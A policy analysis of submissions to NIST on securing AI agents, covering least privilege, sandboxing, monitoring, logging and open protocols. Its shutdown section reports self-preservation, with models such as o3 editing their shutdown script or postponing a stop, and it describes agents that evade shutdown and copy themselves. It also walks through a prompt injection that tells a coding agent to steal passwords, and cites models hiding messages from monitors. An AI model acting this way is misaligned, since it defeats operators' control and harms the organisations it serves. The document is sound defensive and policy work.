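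Giving deployers so much of the work makes practical sense, because only the office manager's employer knows what a cartridge normally costs and which files the agent should not open. But the arrangement also suits companies that sell models. If courts come to treat NIST's guidance as the measure of reasonable care, as Wallsten and Oh Lam expect, a long list of duties for deployers could shift legal blame from the developer to its customers.

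The two roles also overlap, because Anthropic sells finished agents as well as models. It designs the harness and many of the limits for those agents itself, and customers can set permissions but can hardly redesign the harness. Anthropic first released Claude in Chrome, its browsing agent, to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned from them to build safeguards before making it available to all paying users.

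NIST has not settled how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. In May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists these responsibilities among the things to clarify.

### Open protocols and reviewed tools

An agent's usefulness is limited by the services it can reach. If five agents each needed a separate connector for each of 20 services, developers would have to write 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent and each service needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 25 implementations.

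Many agents use MCP for this. Anthropic released it in late 2024, other companies adopted it within months, and in late 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

The case for keeping such protocols open is mainly about competition. Anthropic argues that if anyone can build for the same protocol, AI companies have to compete on the quality and safety of their models, and no company can lock in customers by controlling the connections. Anthropic also objects, on related grounds, to intermediaries that could charge agents for access to websites.

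An open ecosystem also lets in careless and malicious tool makers. Anthropic keeps a directory of connectors it has reviewed but lets users add others, and it advises users to test those in a sandbox before giving them real data. It wants NIST to describe what makes a tool secure by default, how marketplace operators should vet the tools they list, and what users may expect before they connect a tool.

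Amazon's gateway would help with remote tools that change after the review. A rule limiting who may receive messages could have blocked the WhatsApp theft that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The directory keeps out many bad tools before anyone connects to them, and the gateway limits what the rest can do, so a careful company would want both.

Li and colleagues write that MCP and Google's Agent2Agent mostly provide basic security, such as checking who is connecting and protecting messages in transit, but that neither yet covers how one agent should hand a task to another or how much authority should go with it. Anthropic partly agrees, noting that protocols support narrow permissions unevenly.

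Anthropic gave away the Model Context Protocol (MCP) but still gains from its success, since it designed its own products around the protocol. It also helped set up the foundation that now governs MCP, and it asks NIST to treat such industry bodies as credible makers of standards. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the firm whose design becomes the standard gets a lasting advantage over everyone who has to build to it. They don't think any one company is about to capture the process, because the filings come from firms in many parts of the business. An open protocol under a neutral foundation also threatens competitors much less than a proprietary one would.

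### Blueprints or measurements

The developers disagree about how much existing security practice applies to agents. AWS says that securing agents requires extending existing practice, not a new security paradigm. The Frontier Model Forum considers traditional approaches insufficient because they were not designed for risks that come from the model or the harness. It wants to combine fixed limits with defenses that can reason about what an agent is doing.

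In practice, AWS and the Forum disagree mainly about where a company should begin. AWS also sells classifiers that look for prompt injection, and the Forum also wants fixed limits. AWS has the stronger argument for now, because a spending cap works on the first day and doesn't depend on anyone solving prompt injection.

Respondents disagree more sharply about what NIST should write. Li and colleagues want a reference architecture, a template with several layers of defense that companies could use as a checklist when they build, deploy and audit agents. They also want NIST to recommend ways to manage permissions, and they suggest starting from role-based access control, which NIST researchers helped develop and which assigns permissions to jobs rather than to individual people.

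Anthropic would prefer that NIST work on definitions, better tests and sharing incident data rather than recommend designs. It fears that recommended designs, especially for multi-agent systems, would lock in choices before anyone knows which work best.

Anthropic argues that the harness and the environment determine how much harm an attack does, yet it advises NIST to be wary of standards for the product layer, where controls vary between products. Sandboxes and permission lists vary much less than Anthropic's products do, and Li and colleagues report that permission lists and similar limits are already widely used. NIST could describe those controls now and leave the design of multi-agent systems open, since Anthropic and Perplexity agree that the important questions about delegation are unsettled.

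## What security and infrastructure firms argued

Like the AI developers, the security companies advised NIST to plan for attacks that get past the first defense. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters most often recommended least privilege, isolation and runtime governance, meaning rules and monitoring that apply while the agent works. They name Palo Alto Networks, Splunk, Red Hat, Autodesk and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton when discussing these recommendations. Commenters also repeatedly asked for rollback, which returns a system to its state before an attack.

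Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running business applications, describes a six-layer defense in which each layer assumes the one above it has failed. If a hidden instruction gets past the filters on the agent's conversation, the sandbox around the agent's process should contain it. The next layer down is an isolated runtime, followed by a hardened platform on which no agent may run with administrator privileges.

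CrowdStrike (2026) also argued that software has to make the first response to an attack, because some attackers move too fast for an analyst to read an alert and act on it. According to its latest threat report, attackers needed 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they controlled to others on the network, and the fastest took 27 seconds. These figures cover break-ins in general, so they show how little time defenders may have, but not how often attackers hijack agents.

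### A coding agent under attack

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to update an outdated software library in its billing program. The agent reads the library's upgrade notes on a public website, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes the change to a human reviewer. But an attacker has edited the notes to claim that the upgrade works only if the agent first collects the passwords on its machine and uploads them to a "license server", and the model treats this as a real requirement.

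The first control is to limit the agent's access to what the task requires. For this job, the agent needs a key that lets it read and edit the billing code and that expires when the job ends. It does not need access to the live customer database. NVIDIA also recommends secret injection, in which software outside the agent adds a password to a request that needs one, so the agent never holds the password. An agent that followed the attacker's instruction would then find very little.

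Companies do not always limit an agent's access to what its task requires. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each agent session inherits the permissions of the engineer who started it. That makes it easy to trace who is responsible, but an agent working on one project may be able to open every project in the company if a senior engineer started the session.

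Under isolation, the agent works in a sandbox with a copy of the billing code and cannot read other files on its machine. NVIDIA advises companies to also sandbox every tool and startup script the agent launches, since a script running outside the sandbox could fetch those files for the agent.

Egress controls, the next defense, limit outgoing traffic. The sandbox may connect only to the company's code host and the official library registry, so the upload to the "license server" fails. An attacker who knows this can try a permitted site instead, for example by telling the agent to paste the passwords into a public comment on the code host. The company therefore also has to limit what the agent may do at each permitted site. NVIDIA wants a person to approve each exception separately. Exceptions should be rare, because Anthropic found that its users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts.

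A policy check examines each tool call before the harness carries it out. Hayum and colleagues give the example of an agent answering an email that contains a hidden instruction to send the reply, along with the user's calendar, to an attacker. Fixing the agent's steps in advance does not help, because the agent still has to take the reply address from the email. But ordinary code can block the message if the address is not on the user's approved contact list. In the billing example, a similar rule could block any command that searches for password files.

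Hayum and colleagues expect that most users will not write such rules, and want developers to supply safe defaults. Red Hat lets a company's central IT department set minimum rules in a text file, and individual teams can add to them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA also wants companies to catalog each agent's permissions and watch its behavior in real time, because fixed rules work poorly when agents switch between tools.

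Such monitoring usually starts from a behavior baseline, a record of what the agent normally does. For example, an agent's past library updates might have touched a few dozen code files and contacted two servers. If it looks for password files and tries to reach a third server during a new update, either action alone could be innocent, but together they justify an alarm. Baselines are useful because an intruder may have valid credentials. CrowdStrike reports that 35 percent of cloud incidents involved the abuse of valid accounts.

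After the alarm, automatic containment pauses the agent, cancels its key and cuts its network connection, but keeps the sandbox for investigators. Finally, rollback restores the billing code and deletes anything the agent saved to memory after reading the poisoned notes. Hayum and colleagues point out that some actions are much easier to reverse than others. The company can discard a proposed code change or a draft email, but it can't take back stolen passwords and may never recover a payment.

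All seven controls could miss a subtler attack. The hidden line might ask the agent to remove one check from the billing code, so that the program accepts certain unpaid invoices. The agent has to edit that code anyway, and it would not contact an unfamiliar server or read a forbidden file. Only the tests or the human reviewer could catch the change.

A long job gives an attacker more chances to cause serious harm through many small steps, even if each step is within the rules. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed "risk budgets" that cap an agent's total exposure over a job. For a purchasing agent, this could be a monthly spending limit on top of the limit per order. The unit to cap is less clear for a coding agent, since two edits of the same length can carry very different risks.

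### Virtual machines or containers

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition, the maker of Devin, urged NIST to favor virtual machines over containers. Both let many agents share one physical server but separate the agents at different levels.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files and the network. Containers give each agent its own set of files and processes, but they all share the server's kernel. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor runs beneath the virtual machines and divides the physical hardware among them.

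Cognition argues that the shared kernel is dangerous because agents write their own code, run arbitrary commands and probe their surroundings in unpredictable ways. If the billing agent runs code that exploits a kernel flaw, that code can escape its container and reach the files, passwords and network connections of every other container on the server. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker control of a kernel that serves only one session. To get further, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware.

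Cognition overstates the difference when it writes that virtual machines have "no shared attack surface", because they still share the hypervisor and the hardware. Containers that share a kernel also can't read one another's files unless the isolation between them fails. But a hypervisor usually gives an attacker far fewer ways in than a full kernel, and NVIDIA also recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the server's.

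The stronger isolation takes a long time to build. Cognition spent more than a year on hypervisor engineering to give each session its own small virtual machine. It spent more than nine additional months on the software that starts, assigns and shuts down thousands of these machines. That software also has to predict demand so that enough machines are ready when engineers need them.

Cognition got more than security for its money, because an agent with a whole machine can also use a full browser and desktop programs. Cognition can also save the machine's complete state, including its memory and running processes, and shut it down while the agent waits hours or days for a code review. Cognition says containers can't do this reliably, and making it work took the company longer than anything else it has built for its agents. It uses these snapshots to pause work, but a company could also use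 them to return a hijacked agent to an earlier state, though this wouldn't undo changes the agent had already made on other systems.

Cognition's account of the costs is also a sales argument, because it wants companies to buy Devin instead of building their own agents. A company can get this kind of isolation without writing a hypervisor. Red Hat, for example, sells sandboxed containers, which run each group of containers inside a lightweight virtual machine, and has released a preview of a sandbox product for agents. But smaller companies would still need staff to run such systems. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written as if every developer had the resources of a giant cloud company could shut out small developers.

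Virtual machines are most worthwhile where different customers' agents share a server, because one escape could expose every customer. A company that runs a single agent on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it gains much less. Containment also takes continuing work. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into it than into other ways of limiting damage, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures were failures of containment.

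### Watching agents at work

Large companies often have a security operations center (SOC), a team that collects alerts from across the company's systems and responds to attacks. Elastic proposed an "Agentic SOC", which, as Wallsten and Oh Lam describe it, would learn how each agent normally behaves, isolate any that look suspicious and roll back their actions before damage spreads to other systems.

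CrowdStrike uses the same term differently, to mean a center where AI agents do much of the analysts' work, such as ranking vulnerabilities and examining malware. It asked NIST to encourage this use of agents. The two ideas are compatible, but an agent that guards other agents has to read the material an attacker has planted, so the attacker may fool it too. If the guarding agent can shut systems down, a successful injection could cause it to shut down the company's own systems.

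In a later document, CrowdStrike wrote that its analysts retain control over final decisions and that customers define when automated actions occur. This is hard to reconcile with the 27-second break-in, because an analyst may take longer than that to respond. A company could resolve the conflict by letting software pause an agent immediately, which is easy to reverse, and having a person decide whether to delete its work. Pausing an agent that was doing nothing wrong could still delay customers' bills.

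Wallsten and Oh Lam write that commenters considered monitoring essential but immature. Splunk, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, all said that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. Splunk's agreement is notable because it sells monitoring software, but it would also benefit if NIST promoted standards that made such software easier to sell.

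Red Hat's OpenShell, a program for running agents that is still in preview, already logs every network connection and file access in a common format for security events. Knowing which of those events matter is harder. Hayum and colleagues asked NIST to help develop a shared list of abnormal agent behaviors, thresholds for triggering alerts, and ways to coordinate the response. Their model for this work is ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE.

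The firms think a company can probably detect when one of its own agents has been hijacked, because the agent may suddenly request more resources or open unusual data. Outside agents are harder to spot because they can slow down to human speed and vary how they move around a website. Baselines of normal behavior should also work better for some of a company's own agents than for others. An agent that only updates software libraries does much the same thing every week, while a general assistant may book a flight on Monday and edit a contract on Tuesday.

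The Foundation for American Innovation wants companies to report near misses in a standard format, including blocked actions and injections that did no damage. In the billing example, the failed upload would harm nobody and might never appear in an incident report. But it would show that somebody had poisoned the upgrade notes, which other companies' agents may be reading too.

### Logs and privacy

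To work out what happened to the billing agent, investigators would want the text it read, every tool call it made and the servers it tried to reach. Hayum and colleagues note that agents may act differently each time they run, so investigators can't count on repeating the task to see what went wrong. Full logs solve this problem, but they may also contain customers' names, bills and messages. Splunk sells a monitoring tool that makes every prompt and response available for audit.

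Many business customers want their AI provider to keep less data. Some buy zero data retention, under which the provider promises not to store what the customer's software sends to the model or what the model returns. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge good reasons for this, including privacy law and trade secrets, but they worry that providers will be unable to investigate attacks or get better at detecting them.

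They suggested that NIST explore voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep metadata and records of agents' behavior for a minimum period, such as 30 days. Companies could use the data only to identify incidents and manage risk, and only authorized people could see it. The records might show that the billing agent tried to send three megabytes to an unfamiliar server at 2:02 p.m., but not what the upload contained. This could be compatible with zero-retention agreements, which cover the inputs and outputs themselves.

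Metadata would show the attempted theft but probably not the line in the upgrade notes that caused it. Thirty days may also be too short for attacks on an agent's memory, which can take weeks to do harm. Metadata can also be sensitive, because a list of the people a law firm's agent contacts may reveal who its clients are. The customer could sensibly keep full logs on its own systems for as long as it needs them, while the provider keeps only the metadata.

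The California Privacy Protection Agency also responded. Wallsten and Oh Lam list its response as mainly addressing NIST's questions on assessment and its final, mixed group of questions, not the group that covers monitoring. They attribute no recommendation to the agency, so their review does not show whether it would support a 30-day minimum. The state law it enforces bars businesses from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they have disclosed. Keeping data for a short period for security alone would be easier to defend under that rule than indefinitely storing everything an agent reads.

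### Advice that matches products

CrowdStrike advised companies to use AI Detection and Response (AIDR), which it described to NIST as "an emerging security category". It warned that organizations without such a tool could lack crucial information about which agents they have and what those agents can access. On its marketing page *AIDR*, CrowdStrike says it is "pioneering" the category with a product of the same name. If NIST adopted the term, it would be recommending one company's label as well as the functions the label describes.

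Other firms' advice also matches what they sell. Elastic's *Agentic SOCs* promotes the company's "agentic security operations platform" and notes that Elastic already supplies a security service that the US government's cybersecurity agency offers to civilian agencies. Palo Alto Networks markets protection for the "agentic endpoint", meaning the computers that agents run on.

| Firm | Advice to NIST | Matching product |
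|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | AI Detection and Response | Falcon AI Detection and Response |
| Elastic | A security operations center for agents | Agentic security operations platform |
| Red Hat | Least privilege, isolation, runtime governance | Agent Sandbox and OpenShell |
| Palo Alto Networks | Least privilege, isolation, runtime governance | Agentic endpoint security |
| Splunk | The same controls, and better logging standards | AI agent security monitoring |
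| Cognition | Virtual machines instead of containers | Devin, which gives each session its own virtual machine |

Cisco, which owns Splunk, filed a separate response covering all five groups of questions. Cisco's *Zero Trust for Agentic AI* promotes a framework that checks every action an agent takes instead of trusting whatever is already inside a company's network. In *Zero Trust for AI Agents Is Not the Problem*, Barry questioned whether the framework fits the danger. The concern has merit because a hijacked agent has a genuine identity and may request only things it is allowed to have. Cisco's answer is to monitor behavior continuously as well, so the framework depends on monitoring, which commenters considered immature.

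Academic research supports part of the firms' advice. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular open-source agents, including one designed mainly for security and one that NVIDIA built to run an existing agent inside a protected environment. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also gave the code that controlled file access the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-processing code could defeat the file access controls.

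Pirch and colleagues concluded that established operating system techniques, such as isolation and separate privileges, could mitigate many of these flaws. They left out coding agents such as Devin, which usually run in more tightly controlled environments. Their results give buyers good reason to ask for isolation and to test it before relying on it. There is less evidence for detection products. CrowdStrike gave NIST no figures on how many hijacked agents its tools catch or how often they stop an agent that is working properly.

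## What safety and national security groups argued

The security firms wrote mostly about attacks on agents, but the Future of Life Institute was just as worried about agents that nobody has tampered with. It asked NIST to treat advanced agents as "untrusted by default" until they are verified, and called this the most consequential principle NIST's guidelines could set.

Under its proposals, an agent would start with no permissions. It would receive each permission explicitly and for a limited time, and could not pass it on. It would need a person's approval to start more than an agreed number of other agents. A user could shut down any agent and cancel all its credentials from a single screen, and monitoring software could automatically stop an agent instead of only sending an alert.

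### Do models resist shutdown?

The Future of Life Institute relies heavily on an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran it in 2025. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* describes one version:

1. A script gave the model very basic math problems one at a time, and the model had to request each new problem.
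2. The instructions warned that a message might announce a shutdown before the model had finished. In that case, it should "allow yourself to be shut down".
3. The message arrived while problems remained, so a model that complied would leave its task unfinished.
4. The model could edit the script that carried out the shutdown. Some models replaced it with instructions to skip the shutdown, then went on requesting problems.

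In 100 runs per model with an instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script 7 times, codex-mini 12 times and o4-mini once. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models always complied. The figure of 79 comes from a version without that instruction.

One added sentence removed most of the resistance, so o3 was probably trying to finish the problems rather than to survive. Palisade suspected that developers accidentally reward models for getting around obstacles when training them on math and coding. But for an operator, an off switch that fails 7 times in 100 is unreliable whatever the reason.

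The Future of Life Institute expects more capable models to resist shutdown more reliably. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven 2026 models. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's response. In the 63,000 main tests, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

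The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another with fake stop requests hidden in files the agent read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
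| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, obeying genuine stop requests conflicts with resisting fake ones. Gemini stopped for nearly every genuine request but also for most of the fake ones, so an attacker could halt it by adding a line to a spreadsheet. Fable 5 ignored almost all the fake requests, but also nearly a quarter of the genuine ones.

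Signatures did not prevent every failure to stop. In tests built from real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. In one test on another set of tasks, Kimi confirmed a request but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work.

These results count against the prediction that resistance will grow with capability, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3 percent of the main tests on any set of tasks. Unlike Palisade, Biyani and colleagues measured whether agents stop when asked and gave them no chance to tamper with the off switch. Their results still support testing each model before trusting it, since failure rates differ so much between models.

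### Late guidance and fading skills

The Future of Life Institute also argues that guidelines written for today's agents will be out of date by the time they take effect. Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) give an example in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' filing. Federal agencies were already deploying agents while NIST was still writing its agent overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular uses of AI.

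The institute calls distrust "a logical consequence" of this delay, but the delay alone does not justify it. Even a slow rule-making process could produce rules that work for any model, such as a spending cap. Distrust is justified only if newer models are likely to be more dangerous or less predictable, so this part of the argument depends on the shutdown evidence.

The argument about human skills applies even if models behave well. The Future of Life Institute wrote, "Nominal authority is not functional capacity." Suppose a company lets an agent handle its invoices for three years, and the clerks who used to do the work leave or forget how. The manager can still switch the agent off, but then nobody can send the bills, so she may leave it running even if she suspects a problem.

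The evidence that people lose skills when they rely on agents comes from research on industrial automation, not from measurements of offices that use agents. Such a loss is plausible, but verifying agents would not prevent it, and people may lose their skills fastest when they have good reason to trust an agent. A company would do better to have staff practice the work by hand. The institute does ask organizations to check that human control still works over time. It also borrows from nuclear safety the idea of a system that falls back to low autonomy when something fails.

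A harder problem for the institute's proposal is that nobody can yet verify the most advanced agents by its standard, so "until verified" could mean indefinitely. The institute wants assessors with no commercial interest in the agent, and it rejects any test result that does not account for models behaving differently when they detect a test. It also says that detecting such behavior is an unsolved problem.

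### Harm among many agents

The Future of Life Institute warns that a certifier could examine every agent separately, find nothing wrong, and approve a harmful system. For example, two gas stations on the same road might each use an agent to set prices. If each agent learns that cutting its price only makes the other do the same, both will keep prices high. Drivers would pay more even though nobody hacked either agent or told it to collude, and testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem.

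Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent built on the same model, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one agent fails each day. But if they all fail on the same unusual input, there may be no failures for years until all 1,000 fail at once. Each agent's risk is the same in both cases, but companies will find it much harder to get help when they all need it on the same day.

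The institute cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that such effects already occur. It says the agents there invented a religion, hired people outside normal channels and created new malware, none of which their designers intended. It also says that monitoring individual agents cannot detect such dynamics.

Moltbook is weak evidence for that claim. A new religion harms nobody by itself, and hiring a person or writing malware is the act of a particular agent, so it could appear in that agent's own log. The filing also doesn't separate what the agents did unprompted from what their owners asked for, and an owner can easily ask an agent to found a religion. The episode does suggest that designers are bad at predicting what many agents will do in a shared space.

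Hayum and colleagues, writing for CNAS, drew a comparison with the flash crash of 2010, when the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-frequency trading algorithms. This example fits the claim better than Moltbook does, because the harm was a market-wide fall in prices, and a program that sells shares is doing what its owner wants.

But the algorithms were only one cause, and they were much simpler than agents. They also traded on exchanges, which can halt trading for everyone. No single operator can halt all the agents on the open internet, so a chain of failures among them could be harder to stop. However, few agents do anything as tightly connected as trading stocks.

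The best evidence in either filing is "Cooperate or Collapse", an experiment by Piatti and colleagues that Hayum and colleagues cite. Groups of language models had to share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Only two of the 15 models kept the resource from running out. The more capable models did better, but none was reliable. The experiment had no attacker, and catching each extra fish was harmless by itself.

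A certifier could add group tests like this one. They would suit a company that runs all its own agents, but would work less well on the open internet, where the mix of agents changes constantly. The Future of Life Institute concedes that nobody has a validated method for predicting or detecting harmful coordination.

Watching every agent's messages may not be enough. Hayum and colleagues cite research by Motwani and colleagues in which models hid messages to each other in normal-looking text while equally capable models monitored them. More powerful models hid messages better.

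### Agents compared with ordinary software

Hayum and colleagues argue that familiar engineering methods give less assurance for agents than for conventional software, such as a payroll system, because the two differ in four ways.

A conventional payroll program might contain a line of code that sets pay for hours above 40 at one and a half times the normal rate. The programmer can read that line and test it at 39, 40 and 41 hours. An agent that reads timesheets and decides what to pay has no such line. Its behavior can vary even when the input is the same, so nobody can fully specify it in advance.

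If the conventional program overpays someone, the programmer can trace the mistake to a particular line, but can't trace the agent's mistake to a single place in the model. A compromise is also harder to detect in an agent. An intruder in a conventional program usually leaves evidence, such as an altered file, but a hijacked agent might only overpay one contractor slightly, which looks like an ordinary error. As with prompt injection, retraining the model may not fix the fault everywhere.

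The comparison is slightly too favorable to ordinary software. Hayum and colleagues write that developers can test ordinary software's decision boundaries exhaustively, which is true of the overtime rule but not of a large program, which can have millions of possible states and bugs that take months to trace. The difference in patching is clearer, since a programmer who finds the faulty line can usually fix it without changing how the rest of the program behaves.

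### Agents without an owner

Hayum and colleagues also look ahead to what they call "cyberautonomy", when an agent can persist and operate without any human in charge of it. They list the minimum abilities it would need:

- installing itself on outside computers;
- earning money online to pay for them;
- improving itself;
- evading attempts to shut it down;
- copying itself to other hardware.

They think these abilities are "not far off" and note that people are deliberately building platforms for such agents, including one called Conway. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that became popular in January 2026, already restarts itself repeatedly and acts on its user's behalf.

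An OpenClaw agent still has a user, and the filing gives no example of an agent that combines all five abilities. An agent that can copy itself but cannot pay for a server depends on someone else's money or stolen computing power, either of which can run out. If an agent became self-sustaining, a signed stop request would be useless because no operator would be left to sign it.

The filing asks CAISI to research the thresholds at which agents gain these abilities, and to work with platforms such as OpenClaw and Conway to study how agents behave in real use. The threshold research would be useful even if the forecast proves wrong, because it would show which abilities agents still lack. Studying OpenClaw may be harder than the filing suggests, since the agents run on users' own computers and its developers may see little of what they do.

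### Engineering limits for government agents

Siskind and colleagues instead argue that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been able to do. They give no count to support "most", but Palisade's experiment fits the description. o3 could sabotage its shutdown only because it could edit the shutdown script. Had the script run on another machine, the model's tendency to keep working on the problems would have done no harm.

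They recommend a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts with the outcomes an organization cannot accept and works backward to their possible causes. Suppose a federal agency wants an agent to process benefit claims. One unacceptable outcome is that the agent sends thousands of payments to a criminal's bank account. Engineers trace every way that could happen, including a hidden instruction, a mistaken inference or a careless permission. Then they remove the agent's ability to change bank details, which blocks all three.

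The method doesn't require understanding the model's parameters, so it avoids much of the difficulty that CNAS describes. Siskind and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only the outcomes somebody thought of, and they would combine it with monitoring and human oversight.

They want NIST to add minimum engineering requirements to two existing publications, SP 800-160 on secure systems engineering and SP 800-218 on secure software development. The requirements would cover what an agent is authorized to do, how it calls tools, and how its operators control changes to it and contain it, and federal buyers would demand compliance. They also favor adopting OWASP's principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege by giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. NIST would publish interim guidance for agencies that cannot wait for the finished overlays.

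### A list of ingredients for agents

Both the Future of Life Institute and Siskind and colleagues want an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in an agent system. It would work like the software bills of materials that some federal contracts already require. The institute's version would name the model, the harness, the tools and any agent components from other companies, and give their origins, versions and known weaknesses. Siskind and colleagues emphasize training data more and would make the list a condition of selling AI to federal agencies.

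Their filing gives an example of why such a list would help. In February 2026, the security firm Koi found that 824 of the about 10,700 add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, were malicious or unauthorized. An agency with a complete list of its agents' skills could check within minutes whether it used any of the 824.

A list is less informative about training data. Siskind and colleagues want agencies to avoid models trained on data that the Chinese state has shaped through censorship and propaganda. But a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and knowing that some of it came from Chinese state media does not show how it affected the model's answers. An agency would learn more by asking the model about subjects that matter to its work.

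### Access to cyber capabilities

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough when the model is very good at breaking into computers. It wants developers to reserve the most powerful cyber capabilities for users with the expertise, internal controls and traceability to use them responsibly. Some AI companies already run programs like this, but the foundation says that their criteria are opaque and that approval by one company does not carry over to another. It asks CAISI to design a standard credential.

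With a shared credential, a hospital security team that wants a model to search its network for weaknesses, for example, could prove its qualifications once and then use whichever model works best. An independent researcher with the same skills but no compliance department might not qualify. That would fit poorly with the advice from Siskind and colleagues, who want the government to pay thousands of independent researchers for the flaws they find. A credential also could not control models that anyone can download.

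The proposal is at the edge of what NIST asked about, because NIST had excluded the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The foundation's other proposal fits the request more closely. The foundation wants a separate technical layer to oversee agents while they work, because an agent with valid credentials can still drift from its assigned job. It suggests that CAISI explore ways to measure this drift over a whole task. Such a measure requires a precise statement of the task, and the foundation itself asks who should declare the intent that limits an agent.

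### Monitoring in proportion to risk

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, was among the commenters who called logging standards underdeveloped. It had set out its broader position in September 2025 in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which calls for automated systems that spot a failing agent and either stop it or alert a person.

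According to this report, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can undo them, and what its design lets it do. These factors need to be judged separately. For example, an agent that moves a dentist appointment does scheduling, which the report rates as low-stakes, but also sends messages, which it rates as irreversible. The agent may therefore need little monitoring while it searches the calendar but a check before it emails the practice.

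The Partnership on AI also acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agents, and that badly tuned monitoring systems may overwhelm people with alerts or miss serious failures. If a company monitored every agent as closely as one that handles bank transfers, the expense might cancel out any money the agents saved.

The report's 13 authors include people from OpenAI and Microsoft. They also include Caleb Withers, who later helped write the CNAS filing, and Peter Cihon, who was then at GitHub and later became NIST's contact for the request. Similar ideas in these documents are therefore not always independent support for one another.

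### Adoption first or limits first

Siskind and colleagues want federal agencies to use agents and describe their recommendations as "not a call to slow adoption". Hayum and colleagues warn that too much caution could stall adoption, while too little could lead to a serious breach and then an abrupt crackdown. The Future of Life Institute also expects better security to encourage adoption, but it puts the burden of proof on the agent's supporters and wants NIST to work first on reliable shutdown and containment.

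Under both approaches, the benefits agency would deny its claims agent the power to change bank details. The approaches differ on what the agency must show before giving the agent more authority. Siskind and colleagues would require the agency to meet engineering requirements and test the agent against known kinds of attack. The Future of Life Institute would also want evidence that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

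An agency could meet the engineering standard now, and the standard is probably the better choice for a narrow job like processing claims. It offers less protection when an agent has a broad job, because engineers are less likely to foresee every outcome they need to prevent.

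## Whether a model can resist hostile instructions

Most commenters who wrote about indirect prompt injection want several layers of defense, but they disagree about how much to rely on AI. Trained models and AI filters stop many attacks but can't be relied on to stop every one. Ordinary code enforces a rule every time, but only works for rules that someone can express in code.

The Future of Life Institute accepts AI monitors only as a supplement to deterministic controls, because a model that checks another model may fall for the same tricks. It argues that code "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". It also cites research by its president's group at MIT, which found that oversight breaks down predictably when the monitored model is more capable than the monitor. That finding applies better to an agent that is trying to outwit its monitor than to prompt injection, where an outsider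 has to fool both models.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to combine fixed limits with reasoning-based defenses, and it does not rank the fixed limits higher. It cites new agent designs, training methods and Meta's PromptGuard filter as examples of work already under way.

Anthropic's defenses resemble what the Forum recommends, but the company agrees with the institute that an architecture will eventually fail if it depends on the model behaving perfectly.

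All three would probably accept a spending cap on a purchasing agent. The difference matters when no fixed rule covers a harm and the only protection is a well-trained model with a good filter. The institute's principle would bar such an agent from high-stakes work, while the Forum's could allow it.

### Training and filters

Developers train a model to rank instructions by source using examples where the sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that includes the line "forward this to all your contacts". The training rewards the model for summarizing the email and not for forwarding it. Hayum and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on this "instruction hierarchy", which made models more resistant to a range of injections.

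A classifier estimates how likely a text is to be part of an attack, and the harness blocks anything above a set score. Hayum and colleagues are optimistic about classifiers because classifiers have done well against jailbreaks. Testers found only four universal jailbreaks (tricks that work on most forbidden questions) against Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers", and each took an average of 27 hours to find. They found none in 1,700 hours of attacks on the next version, which required only about 1 percent more computing.

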